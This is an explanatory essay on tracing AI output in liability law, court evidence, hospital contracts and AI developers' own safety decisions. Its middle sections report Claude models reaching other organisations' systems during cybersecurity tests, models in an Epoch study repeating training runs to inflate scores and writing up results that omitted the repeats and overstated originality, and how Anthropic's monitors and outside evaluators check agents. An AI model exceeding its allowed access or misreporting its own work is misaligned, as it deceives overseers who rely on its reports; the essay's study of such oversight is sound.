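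How well this works is unknown, because no court has yet heard a case about a product it covers. An assistant already on the market stays under the 1985 rules unless its maker substantially modifies it. Countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and until they do, a patient generally cannot rely on it against a private company. Eversheds Sutherland reported in November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. The details will differ between countries, because Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", which makes the presumptions easier to obtain there.

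A larger gap concerns the hospital, which is not a manufacturer if it only bought the assistant, so a claim against it depends on national law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in ordinary liability rules but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Article 9 obliges only the defendant to disclose evidence to the patient, so a patient who sues the vendor will need some other rule to obtain a log that only the hospital holds.

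### AI output as evidence in American courts

American courts could enforce provenance by excluding AI output that nobody can account for. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The rule applies to an expert who relies on AI, but it does not clearly cover AI output that a party presents without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who introduces a face recognition result but merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

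Judge Furman chairs the committee that drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published for comment in August 2025 would have applied the Rule 702 tests to any "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new text covers only AI. It requires notice to the other side and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.

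Under the committee's draft note, judges should treat provenance as one factor among several rather than a condition for admitting the output. They should look at which records a system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the judge should usually exclude it, but an expert can overcome that objection with validation studies that show a low error rate. The FDA gives makers of clinical software a similar choice.

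None of this is in force, and it may never take effect. The committee decided in May to consult technical experts before going further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October and struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as moving towards shelving the project by 3 November.

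The US Department of Justice has opposed the rule throughout, arguing existing rules are enough. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that trial lawyers feared the first version would burden routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and that other critics feared only wealthy parties could afford the experts. On the other side, the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* describes litigators' warnings that judges accept such evidence at face value.

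The Justice Department is right that rules already exist. A party must authenticate the output of a process, for instance by showing that the process gives accurate results. But Furman points out that this threshold is much lower than the one for reliability, so the existing rules leave a gap. The difficulty of defining AI is a better argument for delay than the claim that there is no problem.

Even if adopted, Rule 707 would not have protected Robert Dillon, the Florida man whom police arrested after a face recognition match. The rule would apply to trials in federal courts, but police used the match to apply to a state judge for a warrant. Rulings on probable cause, such as the recent ones in Kentucky and Arizona, matter more in such cases.

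### Contracts for access to the evidence

A hospital, a vendor or a police force may have a legal duty to explain an output but lack the technical evidence to do so. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article for privacy professionals, Piernot observes that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration, thresholds or later processing. In the dose example, the hospital may have only the text on the screen. The vendor has the standing instructions and the retrieval log, and the developer knows which model version produced the text.

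Suppliers may also refuse to share the information they have. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that makers of forensic AI are reluctant to reveal methods that took years to develop, although a hearing under Rule 707 would probably require their error rates, validation studies and the composition of their training data. A lawyer who wants to use the result then has to prove it is reliable without the information needed to do so.

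The AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to have a written agreement with their suppliers, which should solve part of this problem for those vendors. The July 2026 amendments made breaches punishable by a fine, but the requirement takes effect only when the other high-risk duties do. Until then, a vendor can complain to the Commission through a special channel if it suspects its model developer of withholding information that the act already entitles the vendor to. A hospital that only uses the finished assistant cannot use that channel, and a successful complaint would get the vendor general documentation of the model rather than the log of a disputed dose.

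The hospital therefore has to secure the evidence by contract, and it has the most bargaining power before it buys. Matheson recommends that companies agree with software developers and connected services on access to the information needed to investigate a safety problem. For the dosing assistant, useful terms would specify:

- the fields the vendor must record for each output, including the model version and retrieved passages
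- how long the vendor keeps them, matched to the period in which patients can sue
- how quickly it must produce them, and in what format
- advance notice of any change to the model or instructions
- the same obligations in the vendor's contract with the developer.

The last term matters because a contract binds only those who sign it. If the vendor promises the hospital a record that the developer never agreed to keep, the hospital can sue the vendor but will still have no record. The hospital would also have trouble proving how much money the missing log cost it, so the contract should set the damages in advance or let the hospital suspend payment. A patient usually can't enforce the contract.

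A hospital is better protected if the vendor sends the full provenance record with each dose than if it only has a right to request logs later, because it doesn't have to rely on the vendor cooperating, or still being in business, after an injury. This takes more storage and makes the hospital responsible for protecting the data. Large buyers can insist on such terms more easily than a small clinic, which may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. This is a reason for governments to set minimum terms in their own purchasing, as the US national security memorandum of June 2026 does for changes to AI systems.

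### Could strict rules make records worse?

A company may record less if courts and regulators can use its records against it. The Product Liability Directive leaves some room for this because it covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which excludes logs that were never created. Concern about disclosure was Axon's original reason for not storing the first drafts of police reports.

A hypothetical example shows when a vendor would save money by recording less. In it, twenty patients bring plausible claims worth €200,000 each, and complete logs would reveal a defect in ten cases. The vendor would pay €2 million if it had kept those logs. Without them, it pays only in cases where the court presumes a defect. If the court does so in six cases, the vendor pays €1.2 million. The €800,000 it saves is more than the maximum fine of €300,000 for a small vendor with a turnover of €10 million.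 If the court presumes a defect in 14 cases, the vendor pays €2.8 million, which is €800,000 more than it would have paid with complete logs.

A vendor therefore benefits from keeping logs, even without a fine, if courts presume defects more often than the logs would reveal them. A vendor with a good product, whose logs would reveal a defect in only two of the 20 cases, benefits under either assumption. Vendors with the worst products are the most tempted to record less, so it is not enough to give the average company good incentives.

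The best approach is to make a missing record an offence in itself and to specify what the record must contain. California did this for AI-drafted police reports, and Axon then added a way to keep the first draft. The EU's AI Act will penalise missing logs, but for most systems it does not specify what the logs must contain. Its logging duty might also strengthen patients' claims, because the Product Liability Directive presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the damage in question. Lawyers will dispute whether the logging duty is such a requirement, because a log does not prevent an overdose, but the act requires logs that help to identify risky situations.

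Strict rules may also produce documents that nobody reads. Purolea, for example, had specifications, procedures and production records, all written to satisfy FDA, but had not validated its process. AI can produce such documents with almost no effort, so a regulator that demanded more of them would probably get more unread AI output.

Inspectors can counter this by asking the hospital to show the guideline, kidney test, model version and reviewer behind each dose in a random sample of past doses. If 10% of all its doses were untraceable, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). The hospital could still fabricate missing records, so inspectors should compare some of its answers with logs that others keep.

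## How do AI developers trace the AI output behind their own safety decisions?

AI developers use AI output when they decide whether a model is safe to release, and outsiders can trace little of it back to the raw records. Anthropic, which has published unusually detailed accounts, uses its own models to grade tests, search logs and review its risk reports. But anyone checking a particular finding usually needs the company's permission to see the evidence. No major developer appears to have published a rule that untraceable output may be used only as advice in release decisions. These decisions also affect the hospital, because the vendor of its dosing assistant rents a model that a developer has judged safe.

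### Where AI output enters the evidence

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities and behaviour and publishes the results in a system card. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. In a securities filing of 26 October 2026, the company stated that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do research, including safety research. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company warns in the filing that misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, could compromise that research. It also discloses that AI systems assigned to assess other models have misbehaved.

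AI developers commonly use models to grade safety tests. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 was sandbagging, or deliberately hiding its abilities, Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, according to a passage of the system card quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). If such a grader flags nothing and never misses a case, sandbagging probably occurs in fewer than 0.3% of transcripts. That limit rises to 0.9% if the grader notices only one case in three. A reader therefore needs to know which model did the grading, what instructions it had and what share of planted cases it catches.

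In a November 2026 post, Anthropic advised developers to compare AI graders with human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document how they configured each test so that others can reproduce it (Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

Some AI output is easy for readers to identify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, puts Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment in its own section, after the overall risk assessment. Readers can decide how much weight to give that section, but they can't do the same when the company used AI output to reach a finding, as it did in an investigation that summer.

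On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company found the incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the missed transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them.

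Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read all 9.2 million, so Anthropic had little choice but to use AI. But finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that the scan catches most incidents, because a scan with a 50% chance of catching each one would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Planting a few hundred artificial incidents in the transcripts would measure the scan's detection rate much better.

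The original error occurred because the agents never searched the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. To discover this from a log of what the agents read, an auditor would also have needed a complete list of transcripts from the system that stored them.

### Claude's share of the research

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research group, and means that AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the measure from internal work records, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings.

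These figures matter for safety because Anthropic has a risk threshold for the automation of AI research. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, people may have less time to understand and control what they are building.

Errors could enter an estimate built this way at several points. Claude may have done the work, written the message describing it and then rated that message. If the message exaggerated Claude's contribution, the rating probably would too. The rating could also understate Claude's contribution, for instance if an employee reported a result without mentioning how much of it came from Claude. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

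To make the 26% traceable, the company would have to store each rating with the records it was based on, the model version that produced it, and the instructions that model received. An auditor could then draw 200 pieces of work at random and ask people to rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. This would estimate the share of work that Claude led, with a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is enough to tell 26% from 10%. But if the messages were misleading, they would mislead the human raters too, so the auditor would also have to check some of the work itself.

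### Raw logs beside AI-written summaries

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study, shows how far a model's account of its own research can depart from what the model did. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better method for training language models. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but this fell to 15% after the researchers allowed for slower training and counted only legitimate gains. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

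The models' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method look good if only the best result counts. Suppose a method has no effect, and its scores vary by chance around an average of 50 with a standard deviation of 2. The best of ten runs will score about 53 on average, and someone who doesn't see the other nine scores will think the method works.

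The transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model in training). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only briefly, and only for some of the measures, while Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also overstated how original the methods were. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher with a method derived from SDPO, which it probably knew from its training data. Its description of the method did not mention SDPO, but the researchers could see that it had searched the starting code for that name.

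Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. The study covers one task and a few models, so it can't show how often AI-written summaries mislead. Anthropic has observed a related weakness in Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

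Developers should keep the raw experiment logs behind a safety decision and link them to the summary, just as drug inspectors expect a laboratory to keep its failed tests. Suppose a model tests a new safeguard ten times and reports only the best result. If the program that starts each test numbers it and records its score, other software can compare the ten logged tests with the one in the summary and flag the difference. This check doesn't depend on the model's honesty or on the faithfulness of its written reasoning.

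A person has to decide which tests belong together. A model may discard a run for a good reason, such as a crashed machine, so a mismatch should lead to a question rather than an automatic rejection. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, which reduced the benefit of using AI for the research.

### When a conclusion rests on thousands of steps

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An agent can delegate parts of a task to other agents and save notes for agents that run later. One sentence in a risk report may therefore depend on thousands of steps by several models. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) calls the resulting difficulty of assigning accountability a "problem of many hands".

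Suppose a developer's employee, Ms Novak, asks AI agents to find out how often a new model recommends dangerous drug doses. The agents ask it 10,000 questions and conclude that 0.3% of its answers are unsafe. This example is simplified to five steps.

| Step | Parent | What the agent did | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task authorised by Ms Novak | Divided the work among other agents | Her request |
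| 2 | 1 | Wrote the test program | Instructions from step 1 |
| 3 | 2 | Fixed an error and saved a note in shared memory that answers in mg per kg are formatting mistakes | Output of the test program |
| 4 | 1 | Graded 9,400 answers, found 28 unsafe and skipped 600 given in mg per kg | The answers and the note from step 3 |
| 5 | 1 | Wrote that 0.3% of answers were unsafe | The grades from step 4 |

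If 90 of the skipped answers were unsafe, the true rate is 118 in 10,000, or about 1.2%, four times the reported figure.

To trace this error, an investigator needs a record of which step started each step (its parent) and what each step relied on. Following the parents back from step 5 leads through step 1 to Ms Novak, which shows who authorised the work but misses the harmful note. Following what each step relied on leads to the note, because step 5 used the grades from step 4, and step 4 used the note. The investigator can then follow the same links forward to every other test whose agents read the note. The record should also include the model version used at each step, which the table leaves out.

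Asking another agent to check the conclusion may not help, because an agent that runs on the same model and reads the same shared memory will tend to skip the same 600 answers. Its agreement would then be no more independent than the photo lineup in Robert Dillon's case.

The fullest international statement on such records is the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which sets out research priorities for AI safety and draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents, published with it in July, lists auditability among ten principles, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it runs and afterwards.

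The companion report divides the work among three groups. Agent developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. They should also let users inspect what an agent did for them. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs, make them tamper-evident and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, the operator of the coordinating software has to keep the audit trail coherent across agents and organisations. Under a separate principle, traceable identity, credentials should show on whose behalf an agent acts, so that the log identifies the agent and the person separately.

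None of this is binding. The companion report is optimistic when it describes regulators as converging on automatic, tamper-evident logs complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, one of its main examples, requires automatic logging but does not require the logs to be tamper-evident, and it does not apply yet.

The division of duties also works less well inside an AI company. If a hospital deploys a vendor's agent, the two organisations can compare their logs. When a developer uses its own agents to test its model, one company fills all three roles and writes all the records. Someone outside the company, or at least outside the team under review, therefore needs access to those records.

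### What outside evaluators can inspect

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, with varying access. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. That spring, METR also completed a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

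In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". From examples missing from the public version, they got the impression that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

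Even so, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own internal risk report. They could test its reasoning and saw evidence that the public didn't, but they could not trace a figure back to the transcripts. If an AI-written summary behind the report had omitted failed runs, they would have had no way to notice.

METR had much more information in November. It received extensive non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the public reasoning relies on evidence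 that they cannot see.

The gaps matter because METR and Anthropic partly disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Much of the withheld evidence in the acceleration assessment had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, but independent experts cannot examine it because the published version leaves it out.

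It can also be hard to tell which model the evidence concerns. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the automated research threshold. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, but notes that the estimate concerns a different internal model. METR had also tested an early relative of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released version. Mowshowitz considers the models close enough for his argument to hold. He may be right, but readers can judge this only because the documents distinguish the versions.

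Two arrangements from late 2026 bring evaluators closer to the raw records. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

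| Assessment | What the evaluators can inspect | What the company can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues' October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any part of the review or all of it, though it redacted nothing |
| METR's November assessment of acceleration | Extensive non-public data | Non-public information, including most of the evidence METR found most informative |
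| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Confidential information, and it can request delays |

An embedded evaluator could choose one sentence in a risk report and ask to see every step behind it. They could also compare the agents' logs with records kept elsewhere in the company, such as those from the system that allocates computing time, to look for unreported runs. METR and the other organisations have limited time, and it is not known whether they will do this. The discovery of the fourth cybersecurity incident is encouraging, because Anthropic's staff found the missing transcripts while preparing to hand material to METR.

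### Does any developer limit untraceable output to advice?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have stated such a rule for release decisions, and other large developers don't seem to have either. Anthropic's advice on testing AI graders comes closest, but it doesn't cover what to do with a result that nobody can trace, so a manager could follow it and still count an AI-written finding whose raw logs had disappeared.

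Mowshowitz describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes" whether the model has crossed a threshold. People formally make that final judgement, so all AI output in the process is officially advisory. But by the test the US government's personnel office applies to hiring, an executive who approves the release after reading "0.3% unsafe" has let the agents decide if nobody has looked at the 600 skipped answers.

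AI output routinely decides some matters inside these companies. One of Anthropic's monitors checks every action by the agents on its main internal platform before they take it. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system examines transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies that people see roughly one transcript in every one to two million.

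Monitoring software dismisses nearly all the rest. No company could have people read that many transcripts, and automatic monitoring is much better than none. But if the company cites the low number of serious cases as evidence that its models are safe, it is relying on AI output. To support that number, it would need to know which version of the monitor dismissed each transcript and have people check a random sample of the dismissed transcripts. If they read 3,000 and found nothing serious, the rate of missed serious cases would probably be below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 100 a week among the 100,000 flagged transcripts.

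## Should untraceable output be limited to advice?

Limiting untraceable output to advice is a good rule when the person receiving it can check it some other way. When nobody can, human review may introduce more errors than it catches, and it is safer to exclude the output from the decision.

### The case for the limit

When the hospital found the misprint in its guideline, good records reduced the cases it had to review from 1,800 to 14. An untraceable dose would not appear in that search, so nobody would warn the patient. If a doctor had to work out the dose from the guideline before ordering it, the order would have its own record and would appear in the search.

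The limit also makes it clearer who is responsible. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, describes a complaint that doctors are liable for the faults of systems they can't interpret. If they disagree with such a system, they have no stated reasoning to refute. The usual answer is that the AI is only one part of a doctor's assessment. Under the limit, the hospital would have to make sure that the assessment includes more than the AI's output.

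Reviewers catch more errors when they look at the evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers checked drafts that contained a wrong figure. They corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed the error. In all 16 reviews where they missed it, they had never looked at such a line.

*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI advice in industrial plants, recommends that software keep plant readings, retrieved documents, out-of-date values and the model's own assertions separate. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that a system that mixes these kinds of information cannot show whether a decision rests on observations or on the model's earlier guesses, and is therefore incompatible with the requirements for safety-critical uses. That conclusion seems right for a dose based on a note pasted from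 a chatbot, though regulators sometimes approve systems whose reasoning nobody can follow.

Finally, the limit gives vendors a reason to keep records before anyone is hurt. If doctors need five minutes to review an untraceable dose recommendation and one minute to review a traceable one, hospitals will prefer the vendor with better records. This incentive would work even where no law requires logs.

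### A track record can matter more than an explanation

A traceable dose can still be wrong, so accuracy might seem a better basis than traceability for limiting AI output. Hurricane forecasting is a good test of this idea. Through 6 September 2026, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

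The model learned from past weather and does not solve the equations of the atmosphere. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, told KJZZ in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that forecasters don't know why it gets a forecast right or wrong. Its developer, Google DeepMind, writes in *WeatherNext* (2026) that it is an open question how the model achieves such accuracy from data 100 times coarser than traditional models use.

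Forecasters relied heavily on DeepMind's model in October. Conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the center kept its forecast close to DeepMind's. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. A forecaster who refused to use a model without knowing how it reached its prediction would have given people there a worse forecast.

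But these forecasts are traceable in the sense that matters for the limit, because their origin is recorded, although they lack an explanation. Google has even published the code and parameters of the version that ran during the 2025 season.

The evidence of accuracy also depends on careful records. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain how the center scores itself. It issues a forecast every six hours for fixed times up to five days ahead, and after the season it compares each one with the storm's actual path. If the center issues a special update, the original forecast still counts, so a late correction can't improve the score. Skill is the improvement over a simple baseline, which uses past storms and the current storm's motion:

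skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

If the baseline misses by 500 miles and the forecast by 150, the skill is 70%. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page has individual errors back to 1970.

Such detailed records also show the limits of a model's skill. In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts only slightly, and only up to three days ahead. The European AI model predicted tracks about as well that season, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than historical averages. A good record therefore supports using a particular version of a model for a particular task.

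A hospital would find it harder to build such a record. Forecasters learn within days where a storm went, but hearing loss may appear weeks after a dose and have other causes. If a doctor corrects a dose, the hospital never sees what the original dose would have done. It would have to pay pharmacists to audit a sample.

Despite the hurricane model's record, human forecasters still decide the official forecast. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that AI and physics-based models make different kinds of errors, which helps forecasters judge how uncertain a forecast is. Forecasters also smooth out sudden changes in the predicted track. For Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track forecasts were the most accurate overall but jumped around. The official forecast moved gradually, which made it easier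 to use for planning an evacuation. The hurricane model is therefore a strong argument against requiring explanations, but it does little to show that records are unnecessary.

### The dispute over accuracy and explanation in medicine

Philosophers have debated a similar choice in medicine. Alex John London argues in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods. In 2019 London added that medicine has never depended on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. London called a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

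Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that accurate output does not automatically make patients healthier. Doctors may reject a good system because they can't understand it, or they may misread its output. Some doctors want an AI only to point out suspicious areas of an image, and they may care more about why it chose an area than about its overall accuracy. Hatherley et al. accept that opaque systems could bring large benefits, but they reject the idea that accuracy should always come first.

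The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that models people can understand often perform as well as opaque ones, especially on structured data such as test results. If so, requiring an explanation may sacrifice little performance. Her argument applies better to a program that predicts kidney damage from ten measurements than to an assistant that reads free text.

Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, but they sometimes help. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists using AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the software highlighted the parts of an X-ray that influenced its output. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) proposes an alternative, "institutional explanations", which would tell doctors how the developers designed the system, what they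 did to avoid bias and how they worked with its users.

Some decisions need reasons even when the prediction is accurate. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses withdrawing treatment that doctors expect to fail. Disputes often arise because families do not know whether doctors are stopping treatment because it won't work or to save scarce resources. A better prediction from an opaque system would not resolve that uncertainty.

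London's argument supports using opaque systems, but not unrecorded ones. A doctor can prescribe aspirin without knowing how it works, but still needs to know that the tablets are aspirin and how strong they are. Otherwise, the doctor can't tell whether the trial results apply to them. Similarly, nobody can show that the tests of the hospital's assistant apply to the 400 mg dose without showing which model produced it.

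### Human judgement is also hard to trace

Doctors can't fully trace their own decisions either. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* notes that decisions about whom to admit to intensive care often involve intuition or implicit bias, and that some authors see a double standard in demanding more of AI. People can also be wrong about their own reasons and invent better ones afterwards. A senior doctor who recommends 400 mg from experience may be no easier to audit than the assistant.

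This is a good reason not to demand a complete explanation from AI. But the hospital knows which doctor gave the order and when, and can question that person, arrange more training or restrict what they do. A doctor who misremembers a guideline also endangers just their own patients, whereas a faulty model version can give the same wrong dose in every hospital that uses it. Those hospitals need to know which outputs came from that version.

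Hospitals should also use the comparison to examine human decisions more closely. If an experienced doctor departs from the guideline, the file should record why, whether or not AI was involved. Hospitals would also need to know how often doctors make dosing errors before they could claim that an AI makes fewer. Drapeau notes a similar problem in drug manufacturing. Under the draft Annex 22, an AI should perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but most organisations have never measured the error rate of that process.

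### Lost time and hidden use

The limit could take up a lot of doctors' time. Suppose the hospital's assistant produces 200 outputs a day, 40% of them are untraceable, and each of these takes five extra minutes to check. The checks would add 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours, to doctors' work every day. Doctors would have less time for other patients, whose doses could be delayed, and this can also be fatal.

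Doctors under this pressure could ask a public chatbot on their phones and enter the answer as their own. The hospital would then have worse records than before. The police affidavit in Kentucky that mentioned only "investigative tools" shows how easily a file can omit a machine's role, even under an advice-only policy. Hidden use leaves no log, so it would also be hard to tell whether the limit had made such use more common.

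The vendor can remove much of this burden by logging outputs. Writing a log entry takes a tiny fraction of a second, so many outputs are untraceable because of the system's design, not because tracing them is impractical. In the meantime, the hospital can apply the limit only to safety-relevant decisions, make its own assistant quicker to use than a phone, and avoid punishing doctors who admit to using an untraceable source. If the vendor cannot supply the records and checking takes longer than working without the assistant, the hospital has little reason to use it for dosing.

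### Advice that nobody can check

A harder problem is that limiting untraceable output to advice gives doctors the outputs that are hardest to check. If they can't tell which outputs are correct, their review may make the results worse. A simple calculation shows when this happens.

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Let *L* be the average loss from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of a review. Compared with accepting every output, the average gain from a review is

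*edL* − (1 − *e*)*fL* − *c*.

Suppose 2% of the assistant's doses are wrong and a wrong dose costs €1,000 on average. These figures are invented.

| Kind of review | *d* | *f* | *c* | Average gain per dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look, with no source to open | 30% | 1% | €2 | −€5.80 |
| Comparison with the guideline and kidney test | 70% | 0.2% | €2 | €10.04 |
| Working out the dose afresh | 90% | 0.2% | €10 | €6.04 |

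Even before counting the doctor's time, the quick look prevents €6 of harm per dose but causes €9.80, because the doctor overrides some correct doses and there are 49 of those for every wrong one. It raises the error rate from 2% to about 2.4%. This doctor would have to catch 59% of the errors to break even. A doctor who compares the dose with its sources needs to catch only 20%, because that doctor overrides fewer correct doses.

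More serious harm does not make a weak review worthwhile. If a wrong dose cost €10,000, the quick look would result in a loss of €40 per dose. Hospitals may be most inclined to require a signature when the stakes are high, but that is also when a signature from someone who can't check the dose does the most damage.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads documents. Review lowers the expected loss only if the chance that the output is correct is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the error rate that remains after review. Therefore, no single confidence threshold suits every decision.

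In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians make 736 decisions on dermatology questions, first alone and then with an answer and citations from CORA, an AI system that retrieves medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases, so *e* was 12.5%. The physicians still gave the right final answer in 31 of those 92, so *d* was about 34%. When CORA was right, the physicians' final answer was wrong in 67 of 644 cases, so *f* was about 10%. CORA alone would have been right in 87.5% of cases, so the physicians' review lowered accuracy by about five points. However, these were multiple-choice questions from existing tests, and CORA's model may have seen some of them in training. Doctors also have more information about a real patient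 than they had in these questions.

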